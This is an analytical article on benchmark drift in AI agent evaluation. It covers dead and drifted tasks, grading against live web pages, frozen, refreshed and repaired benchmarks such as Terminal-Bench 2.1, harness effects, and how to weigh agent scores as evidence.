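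A single expiry rate would also have to cover tasks that stay valid for very different lengths of time. A question about a novel's author may stay valid for decades, while a flight search expires on the day of departure. A benchmark's rate depends on its mix of tasks, their age, the tester's location and what counts as expired. Even Terminal-Bench, which runs in a sandbox, has tasks that depend on outside services.

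### What dead tasks do to a score

Let e be the share of tasks that no agent can complete, and L the agent's score on the tasks that still work. If the grader correctly fails every attempt at a dead task, the observed score is

S = (1 − e) × L

An agent that completes 80% of the tasks that still work scores 76% if 5% of the benchmark's tasks are dead, about 70% if 12% are dead and 60% if 25% are dead. A perfect agent's score equals the share of tasks that still work.

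Suppose a developer tests agent A in January, when 2% of the tasks are dead, and it completes 70% of the live ones. Its score is 0.98 × 70%, or 68.6%. In October another developer tests agent B, which completes 76% of the live tasks, but by then 14% of the tasks are dead, so its score is 0.86 × 76%, or 65.4%. Agent B scores about 3 points lower than agent A even though its completion rate on live tasks is 6 points higher.

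In general, the better agent B appears worse whenever

L_B / L_A < (1 − e_A) / (1 − e_B)

Here the right-hand side is 0.98 / 0.86, or about 1.14. Agent B would have to complete about 14% more of the live tasks than agent A, or 80% instead of 70%, to match agent A's score. If agent A's developer repeated the test in October, agent A would score 60.2%, and the two agents would be ranked correctly again. The gap would be 5.2 points instead of 6, because dead tasks shrink the difference between agents tested at the same time but don't reverse it.

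Decay erases small leads most easily. At Pan and colleagues' first rate, 12.3% a year, an unchanged agent that scores 80% would lose about 0.9 points a month. A rival with a 2-point advantage would lose it if tested a little over two months later. At the rate from the three-month check, the delay would have to be about six months.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues provide a real check of the formula, because they ran one agent on both the full WebVoyager set and their reduced one. It scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 they kept. With 107 of 643 tasks removed, e is 16.6%, and the formula predicts 0.834 × 69.2%, or 57.7%. The actual score was 2.6 points higher because the judge accepted 17 of the 107 removed tasks. A fuller version of the formula allows for this:

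S = (1 − e) × L + e × D

where D is the pass rate on the supposedly dead tasks, here 17/107 or 16%. The 17 passes have at least two possible explanations: some tasks on the list may still have been possible, or the judge may have passed failed work. Either way, dividing the observed score by 1 − e would give 72.3%, which is about 3 points too high.

The same paper also shows how comparing scores from different sets of tasks can reverse the order of two agents. The agent above uses a separate trained component for each type of skill. The researchers' main agent uses one component for all of them and scored 65.5% on the 536 tasks, which is 5.2 points higher than the other agent's 60.3% on the full set. When both are scored on the 536 tasks, the main agent is 3.7 points behind, although that difference isn't statistically significant.

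Removing blocked sites from Online-Mind2Web made almost no difference. The first agent scored 25.7% on all 300 tasks and 26.1% after the researchers dropped 20 tasks on nine sites, which implies that it had passed 4 of the 20. The researchers dropped a site if at least half of its trials ended at a bot check, so some trials still got through. On drugs.com, for example, the check stopped 9 of 16 trials. Treating such tasks as completely dead would overstate e.

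Dead tasks and newly easy ones can also cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 60% of a benchmark. A year later, 8% of the tasks are dead, and the answers to another 12% have appeared online, so the agent gets all of those right. If it still completes 60% of the remaining 80%, its score is 0.80 × 60% + 12% = 60%, even though a fifth of the benchmark has changed. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark hasn't drifted.

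Website changes may have helped reverse a ranking in an older comparison by Pan and colleagues. MindAct, a 2023 model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages, chose the right step on those pages 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites in 2024, MindAct reached 25.5% of the key nodes and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. However, the comparison covers 40 tasks, and the researchers switched from saved to live pages and changed the measure at the same time, so changes to the websites may account for only part of the reversal.

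*RMSWeb* avoids much of this problem for its own models by testing them all within the same period. Its results table also lists published scores from other teams, which used different task sets and harnesses. Those scores provide some context, but a difference of a few points between them and the paper's own scores isn't enough to show which model is better.

### EverydayBench: grading against today's web

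A benchmark can avoid stale reference answers by fixing the conditions a good result must meet instead of the result itself. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) does this for 77 human-written tasks in areas such as shopping, travel, careers and public affairs, with an average of 7.6 conditions per task. One task is to find a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day of backpacking. Many bags could qualify, and a different set may qualify next month, so the agent can choose any bag that meets the conditions.

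Grading has three parts:

- Programs check what they can verify from the agent's submission alone, such as sums, consistency between fields and the structure of files.
- A model compares the agent's factual claims with the web pages it cited, using the pages as they are at the time of grading.
- A model judge then scores each component of the work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5 and the findings from the first two checks.

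The overall score is a weighted average of the component scores. A task passes if the overall score is at least 85% (an average of 4.25 out of 5) and no component scores below 3. A failed check doesn't automatically fail the task, because the judge decides how much it matters. If the grader can't open a cited page, it records the claim as unverified, not false.

Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Claude Code, tied for the highest pass rate, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Of all 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed.

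The live check can catch errors that an old answer key might reward. When asked for the next meetings of eight machine-learning conferences, GPT-5.6 Luna in one harness wrote that CVPR 2027 would be in Nashville, where an earlier meeting was held, but the page it cited listed Seattle.

The researchers tested these checks by planting 472 errors in agents' work, such as changed prices and swapped citations. The grader caught 90.7% of them. It also flagged 11.7% of unaltered claims, so some correct claims lose credit. On 90 claims that two people also labelled, the grader agreed with them somewhat less than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.71 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

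### Old outputs against fresh runs

Huang and colleagues then ran two experiments to separate the effect of old output from the effect of harder tasks. In the first, they saved one set of agents' outputs for all 77 tasks and graded it three times, so that only the web changed between gradings.

| When the saved outputs were graded | Average score | Change from the first grading |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 68.98% | |
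| After 20 days | 63.01% | −6.0 points |
| After 30 days | 61.42% | −7.6 points |

Inconsistent grading by the judge is unlikely to explain the decline. When the researchers graded another saved run five times without a long delay, the results differed by at most 0.74 points. The average score fell by about 0.3 points a day over the first 20 days and half as fast over the next ten. The decline may have slowed because prices and availability change first and other facts later, but three measurements are too few to establish a pattern.

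These are average scores and can't be compared directly with the pass rates. The effect on passes could be larger, because many runs score just above the pass mark. In the 19 main combinations, 31.72% of runs passed at 85%, and 18.39% would pass at 90%. If every run lost 5 points, the pass rate would fall by roughly two fifths. Real losses would vary, since a report on a stable subject might lose nothing while a list of hotel prices might lose a lot.

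In the second experiment, three agents, all running in OpenAI's Codex, attempted the tasks twice, 30 days apart, and the researchers graded each run promptly. Scores did not fall systematically, and the agents' ranking by average score stayed the same.

Together, the two results suggest that the tasks didn't become noticeably harder during that month. An agent asked on day 30 could find a bag that was available on day 30, while the recommendation from day 0 had lost some of its support. A benchmark with a fixed answer key would show the opposite pattern, assuming the key is never updated:

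| Grading method | Old output, graded later | New run, graded promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer key | Same score | Score falls as the key goes out of date |
| Check against live pages | Score falls as the pages change | Roughly the same score |

The delay before grading can therefore affect how agents compare. If evaluators grade one agent's work the same day and a rival's 20 days later, the first agent could gain about 6 points from the timing alone. The decline in scores also shows how long the work stays useful to a user. Someone who receives a product comparison today and buys next month should check the prices again, even if the comparison was perfect when delivered.

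Some of the 7.6 points reflect claims that may still be true, because a claim also goes unverified when its page moves or starts to block automated visitors. The average doesn't separate these cases from claims that became false, though the difference matters to a buyer. A higher price changes the decision, while a broken link may only waste a few minutes.

The evidence from fresh runs is also limited to three agents, one harness and one month. Ordinary differences between runs could have hidden a small increase in difficulty. A longer gap could also bring back the first kind of decay, because fixed conditions can become impossible to meet, for example if prices rise until no suitable bag costs less than $75.

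## Can a benchmark be frozen, refreshed or repaired?

Benchmark makers have three main remedies for drift. They can freeze tasks in a closed copy of a website, refresh a benchmark that uses live sites by replacing tasks or updating their dates, or repair faulty tasks and release a new version.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The same tasks for every agent, whenever it runs | Later changes to the web, and sites that nobody copied |
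| Refreshing | Real, current sites | A fixed set of tasks |
| Repairing | Most tasks, and what they were meant to test | Direct comparison with scores from the old version |

### Six designs of the same three websites

A frozen site preserves one design, and an agent's score may depend on which design the makers copied. *TimeWarp*, from March 2026, tests this with closed copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site has six versions with the same content and tasks, but with designs modelled on different periods of the web. The oldest versions have features such as a search box at the bottom of the page, and the fifth version of the shop has pop-up advertisements.

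Each agent attempted 103 test tasks three times in every version. The table gives success rates in percent. A labelled screenshot is a picture of the page with a number on each item the agent can click.

| Model and what it receives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
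| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshots | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

With labelled screenshots, Qwen would score 4.5% on a benchmark frozen at the second design and 21.4% on one frozen at the fourth. The ranking also changes, because Gemma leads on the three older designs and Qwen on the three newer ones.

Results are steadier when agents read a page's code, probably because a redesign changes the code less than the page's appearance. Qwen's scores still span 7.4 points across the six versions, but with 309 trials per version, chance alone could produce a spread of about 6 points even if Qwen performed equally well on all of them.

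Training on a single design can make an agent less adaptable. After the text model Qwen-3 4B was trained on the first version, its score rose from 22.0% to 23.0% on that version but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on the fifth. Training on the first five versions raised its score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. However, Llama-3.1 8B, which started near zero, improved on every version even when trained on only one. All the models tested were small and open, so the results may not apply to today's leading agents.

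### Adding the web's faults to a closed copy

Simulated sites also tend to work more smoothly than real ones. *WebForge*, from April 2026, tries to make them more realistic by having AI agents build them. One agent plans a task. A second builds a site for it, using real product information, images and news text. A third corrects faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. A fourth replays the known solution in a browser and keeps the task only if the solution reaches the expected answer within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check.

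Each site is a set of files that opens in a browser without any outside service, so little about it can change over time. Grading needs no database either. In a train-ticket task, the site could record the agent's choices in the browser and turn them into a code, which the agent would report at the end. The grader would only have to compare that code with the expected one. The sites can also give misleading codes for wrong results, so that an agent can't tell from the code whether it succeeded.

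The 14 tested model set-ups scored between 12.7% and 75.9%, so the tasks separate strong models from weak ones. However, the main experiments didn't compare sites with and without the added annoyances, so they can't show how much the annoyances affect scores. The solvability check may also have removed some good tasks that the checking agent failed to replay.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measured how website faults affect scores by placing a program between the agent and the website to delay pages or replace them with errors. This required no changes to the benchmark or the agent, and scores stayed about the same when the program only passed traffic through. The table gives success rates in percent for agents running on GPT-4o. REAL is a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular websites.

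| Benchmark | No faults | Network error | Server error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |

A person would usually reload the page after an error, but the agents often gave up. On WebArena, a network error cut the average attempt from 12.6 steps to 3.2. WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, which may explain why server errors did less damage there. According to the paper's results table, adding an instruction to refresh the page recovered nearly all of WebVoyager's losses, but the text puts the gain for server errors at only 0.25%, so that result is uncertain.

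These drops don't show how much lower a score would be on the live web, because that also depends on how often faults occur. If a share f of trials meets a fault, then

expected score = (1 − f) × score without faults + f × score with faults

If 5% of WebArena trials met a network error, the score would fall only from 12.4% to about 12.0%. An evaluator would need to know what share of trials meet an error on the sites in question to use the results as a forecast. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may recover better.

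Artificial faults can also be unrealistic. Kara and colleagues delayed some of the scripts that make buttons and images work. The delays hardly affected WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts, but disrupted the simulated sites more because they have only a few.

### Do frozen results carry over to live sites?

*WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a small test in which three models attempted both its own tedious tasks on WebArena's simulated sites and 70 tasks on real websites.

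| Where the tasks ran | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sites | 3.4% | 36.8% | 48.3% |
| Real sites | 5.7% | 24.3% | 31.4% |

The models finished in the same order on both, but the two stronger ones scored about a third lower on the real sites. The tasks were also different, so the websites alone can't be assumed to explain the drop. On the real sites, GPT-5 solved 22 tasks and Gemini 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence suggests that the large gap between GPT-4o and the other two carries over to real sites, but not that the exact scores or the order of the top two do.

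Some tasks lose their purpose when frozen. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* introduces KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a subject online and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Its makers rejected saved pages because limiting the sources would make searching much easier. They also ruled out the Internet Archive, which restricts how fast agents can load pages and has broken copies of some smaller sites.

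*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live tests complement each other, and that a fair comparison requires matched conditions but not identical runs. Two agents can therefore be compared on live sites if they face the same kinds of task with the same access, grader and budget. Repeated runs in matched pairs would help, because both agents would then find websites in roughly the same state.

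### Replacing a task with one of "similar difficulty"

Live benchmarks need new tasks when old ones stop working. Xue and colleagues promise to replace outdated tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of "similar difficulty level". KNOWS, from September 2026, has a more detailed policy. Its makers will periodically check by hand 23 web addresses and the 20 tasks whose reference data comes from websites. If changes to a site significantly alter a task's difficulty, they will update or replace the task, record the change as a new version and archive the old one. Replacements should have "similar complexity and scope".

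Neither promise guarantees comparable scores. Suppose 30 of 300 tasks expire, and an agent used to pass 40% of them. If it passes 70% of the replacements, its score will be 3 points higher than before the tasks expired, although the agent hasn't changed. In general,

change in score = share of tasks replaced × (pass rate on new tasks − earlier pass rate on old tasks)

This formula uses agents' pass rates, so a measure of difficulty for people may not help much. Under Online-Mind2Web's step counts, for example, a 12-step task and a 40-step task would both be "hard". Even tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. In *TimeWarp*, people scored 97.1% on all six designs, while Qwen's results from labelled screenshots ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%.

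Tasks that only get new dates need the same evidence.

Reusing a task's structure is a sensible way to create a replacement, and KNOWS already creates variants this way. For example, it turned a request for a school presentation on the history of video games into one on gene editing. Each kind of task has at least five variants, so it is possible to measure how much agents' scores differ between them before adding another. This would require partial scores, because even the best agent fully completes fewer than 3% of the tasks, and two tasks that every agent fails would look equally hard if only full completion counted.

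### Linking two versions with the same agents

The best evidence of similar difficulty comes from running the same agents on the old and new tasks. This also produces a link between the two versions, which in its simplest form is a straight line:

predicted new score = a + b × old score

Suppose one agent scores 40% on the old version and 42% on the new one, and another scores 60% and 64%. The line through these points has b = 1.1 and a = −2. On this line, an agent that scored 50% on the old version would score 53% on the new one.

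Fitting a line that relates old benchmark scores to new ones requires many agents, both weak and strong, because a new task may be easier for one group and harder for the other. Two agents are enough to draw a line, but not to estimate how far other agents might fall from it. Each agent also needs several runs, because random error in the old scores makes the fitted line too flat.

Benchmark makers can keep one agent's score the same by choosing replacements that it passes at the same rate as before. Other agents' scores may still change, so the makers should test the replacements on agents they didn't use to choose them.

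Tasks on live sites, such as flight searches, can also expire, after which nobody can run new agents on them. Benchmark makers can prepare for this by keeping spare tasks and testing them alongside the current ones while both still work. They can also keep as many old tasks as possible so that agents can be compared on a shared set.

### How an audit found 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench runs in a sandbox, but it still needed repair. Before releasing version 2.0, its makers had people and language models review its 89 tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat the graders. Within months, more than 50 fault reports from users were open. A November 2026 paper by Buchanan and colleagues describes the audit that led to version 2.1.

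The audit has four steps:

- An AI agent gathers the task's files, records of earlier trials and users' reports.
- A second agent looks for faults, assigns a category and proposes a repair.
- A third agent runs the reference solution, challenges the finding and checks whether the repair deals with the cause.
- Human maintainers decide whether to accept the change. The agents can't make changes to the benchmark themselves.

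The researchers settled the categories in a pilot on 15 tasks and about 1,500 earlier trials. They then found that 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark, needed repair. Earlier audits and public reports had identified about half of these. Some tasks had more than one fault.

| Type of fault | Tasks | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between instructions and grader | 16 | The grader required something the instructions left out, or rejected valid work |
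| Task drift | 12 | A software package, online service or web page had changed |
| Environment | 8 | The task allowed too little time, memory or processing power, or the set-up was unreliable |

One mismatch was in a task that asked the agent to speed up a database query. The grader also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention, so the maintainers added that requirement to them. To fix drift, they removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise fixed it to a particular version. Where limits were too tight, they raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed.

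A repair can change a task's difficulty. Before Terminal-Bench 2.1, the AI company Z.ai released its own corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where the instructions and grader did not match, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the grader checked. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the grader because stating its requirements can give away part of the solution.

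Z.ai also adapted the tasks' software to one harness, Claude Code. It reports that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Scores from the two corrected editions therefore aren't interchangeable, even though both started from the same 89 tasks.

### Why running the reference solution catches drift

A reviewer who reads a drifted task may find nothing wrong, because the change is outside the task's files, such as in a package that the task downloads. Rebuilding the environment and running the reference solution exposes the problem if the download, the solution or the grader no longer works.

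The AI reviewers were much less reliable on drift than on other faults. Claude Code and Codex agreed well on the main type of fault across all 89 tasks (kappa 0.80). Cheaper models agreed moderately about mismatches and environment faults (about 0.6) and poorly about drift (0.21 to 0.41). The researchers therefore relied on the reference solution to detect drift.

Every reported case of drift broke the reference solution, partly because the check can't detect drift that leaves the reference solution working, such as an answer appearing online.

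Agents may still be able to do a task whose reference solution has broken. The reference solution is a fixed list of commands, while an agent can look for another package when one has disappeared. For four of the drifted tasks, the maintainers changed only the reference solution. Agents' pass rates stayed the same on one of those tasks and fell by 5 to 7 points on the other three, probably by chance, since what the agents had to do hadn't changed.

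Drift had raised scores on at least one task. A faulty build had left the grader without the correct data to compare against, so it accepted bad work. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

The whole audit had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final list of 28 repaired tasks, which means it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28. The audit helped produce the list, so these figures don't measure how well it finds faults independently.

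A test on another collection, Harbor-Index, is more informative. People reviewed all 34 tasks in a random sample, including those the audit had passed. They confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks it had flagged. They also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent verdicts and a question with two plausible answers. The audit helps people decide which tasks to check first, but a task that passes may still be faulty.

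### What the repairs did to 19 agents' scores

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 pairings of model and harness on both versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The fitted link was

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 would be expected to score about 54% on version 2.1.

Repairs to 28 tasks raised the average score across agents by about 4.2 points, and five of those tasks account for about 3.4 points of that gain. Each of the five had a pass rate of 15% or less before the repairs and more than 50% afterwards. In one, agents had to write a single file that works in both C and Python, and the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks, partly because some graders had become stricter.

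The gains were uneven. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line and climbed three places, while Codex with GPT-5.4 fell below it. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order. If there are no ties,

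ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an agent moved and n is the number of agents. For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that Σd² is about 48, so a typical move was between one and two places. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.881 to 0.979.

This is good evidence that the repairs kept the broad order, but weaker evidence that refreshing a benchmark generally does, because the two versions share 61 unchanged tasks. A version with 89 new tasks could change the order much more.

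### How much of a harness gap is speed?

Buchanan and colleagues also used version 2.1 for the time-limit experiment in which a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 mostly closed. The faster harness was OpenAI's Codex, and the slower was Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, Codex led by about 30 points at the standard limit but by only about 5 when agents had up to 32 times as long.

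Codex is still the better choice within the original time limit, but there is less reason to prefer it if the job can run overnight.

More than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI to 68% under Claude Code, but these harnesses ran different models, so the figures don't show which harness is faster. When time runs out, the grader still checks whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed.

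Few runs still timed out at 32 times the standard limit, except with the small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

The repairs also changed which model scored higher with extra time. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on version 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. This comparison uses pass@k, so the order could differ on pass@1.

### Which comparisons survive a new version?

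A large gap between two agents tested on the same version will probably remain after a limited repair. Repairing 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench moved no agent more than three places, so an agent near the top is unlikely to have owed its position to those tasks. Small gaps are less secure, because an agent that leads its nearest rival by 3 points could fall behind if the repairs help the rival more.

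Raw scores from different versions shouldn't be compared directly. Suppose one agent scored 58% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a newer one scores 62% on version 2.1. The line linking the two versions predicts that the older agent would score about 62.4% on version 2.1, so the apparent 4-point improvement disappears. The agents may still differ, because an agent's score can be more than 7 points away from the line.

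The safest solution is to run the older agent on the new version with the same time limit and harness. If the older agent is no longer available, evaluators can compare the two agents on the 61 unchanged tasks, as long as they have results for each task and the other conditions match. This comparison leaves out the repaired tasks, most of which are hard, so it may miss an improvement on hard tasks.

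## How much weight does an agent score deserve, and for how long?

Most people use a benchmark score to support a claim, such as that an agent can take over an office's train bookings. The same score can support some claims better than others. To weigh a score, readers can first write down the exact claim, including which agent will do which work, how often it must succeed and who checks the result. They can then ask how much more likely the score would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

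### One score, three claims

The answer to that question is called the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(score | claim true) / P(score | claim false)

A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way. A reader who already has an opinion can update it by multiplying the odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × LR

Suppose a developer announces that its agent passed at least 90% of 100 ticket-booking tasks, and an office manager wants to know whether it would book the right ticket for at least 95% of staff without supervision. The numbers here are invented. If the agent is that reliable, it has perhaps a 90% chance of scoring that high, since a strict grader or a few broken tasks could still lower its score. If it isn't, the chance is perhaps 30%, because many agents that handle complete instructions well fail on vague ones.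 The score is therefore 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, times as likely if the agent is that reliable. A manager who began with a 20% belief that it was would multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by 3 to get 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

If the developer tried five settings and announced only the best result, the chance of reaching 90% might rise to 98% for a reliable agent and to 55% for an unreliable one. The ratio of those chances would drop to 1.8, and the manager's probability that the agent is reliable would drop to 31%, even though the announced score is the same.

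The table applies the original announcement to two more claims.

| Claim | Chance of the score if true | Chance of the score if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can sometimes book such a ticket | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| It books the right ticket for at least 95% of staff, unsupervised | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| It will replace the person who arranges travel | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |

A 90% score is strong evidence that an agent can book tickets, because one that can't would need a very faulty grader or leaked answers to reach it. The score is weaker evidence that the agent could replace a person, since nearly all the agents an employer would seriously consider would do well on tidy bookings. Which of them could replace a person depends on disputed refunds, missing information and who pays for mistakes, and the benchmark tests none of these. (If the comparison included weak agents,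 the likelihood ratio would be higher, but the starting odds would be much lower.) NIST acknowledged in its January notice that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of evaluation, and a month's trial in the office would be far better evidence that an agent could replace a person.

The number readers skip most often is the probability that an agent would get the score even if the claim about its ability were false. To estimate it, it helps to list the ways the agent could have scored that high without that ability.

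A model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. These correlations don't show how well any of the benchmarks predicts performance in a job.

### Lenient tests for danger, strict tests for reliability

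The claim also determines how strict the success rule should be. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 10% of attempts. A single attempt would fail 90% of the time, so one failure is almost no evidence that the model is safe. If the evaluator allows 30 attempts and counts any success, the model would fail all of them only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A model that can't do the task would always fail, so 30 failures are about 24 times more likely from that model than from one that succeeds 10% of the time.

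Failure under a lenient rule is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can't do the task. More time, a better harness and partial credit also make failure more informative, because they remove reasons for failing other than lack of ability. Epoch AI follows similar logic when it combines benchmarks into one index. It takes each model's highest score across settings to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

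A test is good evidence of reliability only if an unreliable agent would probably fail it. Suppose an agent must complete 20 typical requests in a row. An agent with a 98% success rate would pass 67% of the time and one with an 80% rate about 1% of the time, so the better agent is about 58 times as likely to pass. If the test required only one success in 20, both agents would pass almost every time, and the result would be worthless as evidence of reliability.

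Repeated attempts give a grader more chances to pass a failed run by mistake, so someone has to check the runs it passed. A strict rule can fail an agent over a fault that nobody would mind.

Scores of 0% and 100% also need care. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero for both, even though the true success rate may differ from the score. In tests of ten attempts each, an agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail every attempt in about one test out of 20.

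### Which way does each choice push the score?

The next table lists common design choices. "Up" means the score tends to be higher than the agent's success rate at the real work, when it gets one attempt and must complete the whole job.

| Design choice | Direction | Disclosure that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Only tasks that a program can score | Up | How the makers chose tasks and what they left out |
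| Answers available online or in training data | Up | Dates of the tasks and the training data, and a log of the pages the agent opened |
| Tests instead of a user's acceptance | Up | Expert review of a sample of passes |
| Partial credit or a low pass mark | Up | Share of tasks with full credit |
| One success in several attempts is enough | Up | Number of attempts, who picked the result, and pass@1 |
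| Every attempt must succeed | Down | Number of attempts, and pass@1 |
| Best of several runs or settings | Up | Every run and setting tried |
| Grader errors | Either | An audit of both passes and fails |
| Harness | Either | Name, version, tools, instructions and step limit |
| Tight limits on time or memory | Usually down | The limits, and the share of trials that hit them |
| Crashed trials | Up if dropped, down if failed | Number of crashes and how the evaluator counted them |
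| Drifted tasks | Either, often down | Run date, and a recent check that each task still works |
| Subset or repaired version | Either | Version number and list of tasks |

The table is more useful for finding the one or two unknowns that could overturn the claim than for correcting the score. Counting the "ups" and "downs" won't give a corrected score because the effects differ greatly in size and can overlap. For example, a retry may succeed only because the grader wrongly passed it.

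An agent's score often depends partly on its harness. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the harness alone changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer that announces a 5-point lead using its own harness may therefore have built a better harness, a better model or both.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%, a gain of 9.5 points. Adding a search tool to an otherwise identical harness raised scores by only about 2 points,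 but that was enough to reverse the order of two models.

These examples show that harness effects can be larger than the gaps on a leaderboard. They support the general claim less strongly, because the six models are all near the top and so differ little from each other. The claim covers only models of comparable ability, so it doesn't mean that a good harness would make up for a weak model. Whether or not the general claim holds, Zhang and colleagues are right to propose that evaluators either run every model in one named harness, or run several models in several harnesses and publish the score for every combination.

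The service that runs the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned errors because of traffic limits, and others cut answers short. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model scored the same at all three effort levels. MiniMax, a model developer, reports a 23-point gap on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Faults like these mostly lower scores, and Epoch AI found they affect new models more than established ones.

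Epoch AI says in one passage that the harness has the biggest influence on scores, and in another that the hosting company does. It measured the two on different benchmarks, and in the hosting experiment it counted errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published results. It is therefore unclear which of the two matters more.

Missing tasks are easier to handle, because a reader can calculate the most they could change the score. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. If an agent scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have passed.

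Some choices don't matter much. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness for an open OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores from repeated runs with the same settings varied just as much.

### What do benchmark papers disclose?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi started with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which one to cite. For *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), they then checked the papers and public code of eight agent benchmarks and four older non-agent benchmarks. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

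| Field | Agent benchmarks, mean | Older benchmarks, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost, so a reader can't tell whether a score came from one cheap attempt or an expensive search through many. None identified the exact software environment either. Several gave a label for it, but the label's owner can later attach it to different software, so two people following the same instructions a year apart may run different tests.

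In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, including the harness field raises the agent papers' average from 0.36 to 0.38, although they suggest that it lowers the average.

One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the decisions look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper received 0.5 for model settings after stating its sampling method and that it made one attempt per task. AgentBench, a set of eight environments for testing agents, received 1 for stating much the same things. Neither paper named the software that ran the open models. Changing one such decision moves a paper's overall score by 0.1 but the average for the eight papers by only about 0.01. A second auditor who applied a stricter standard throughout could still shift the averages considerably.

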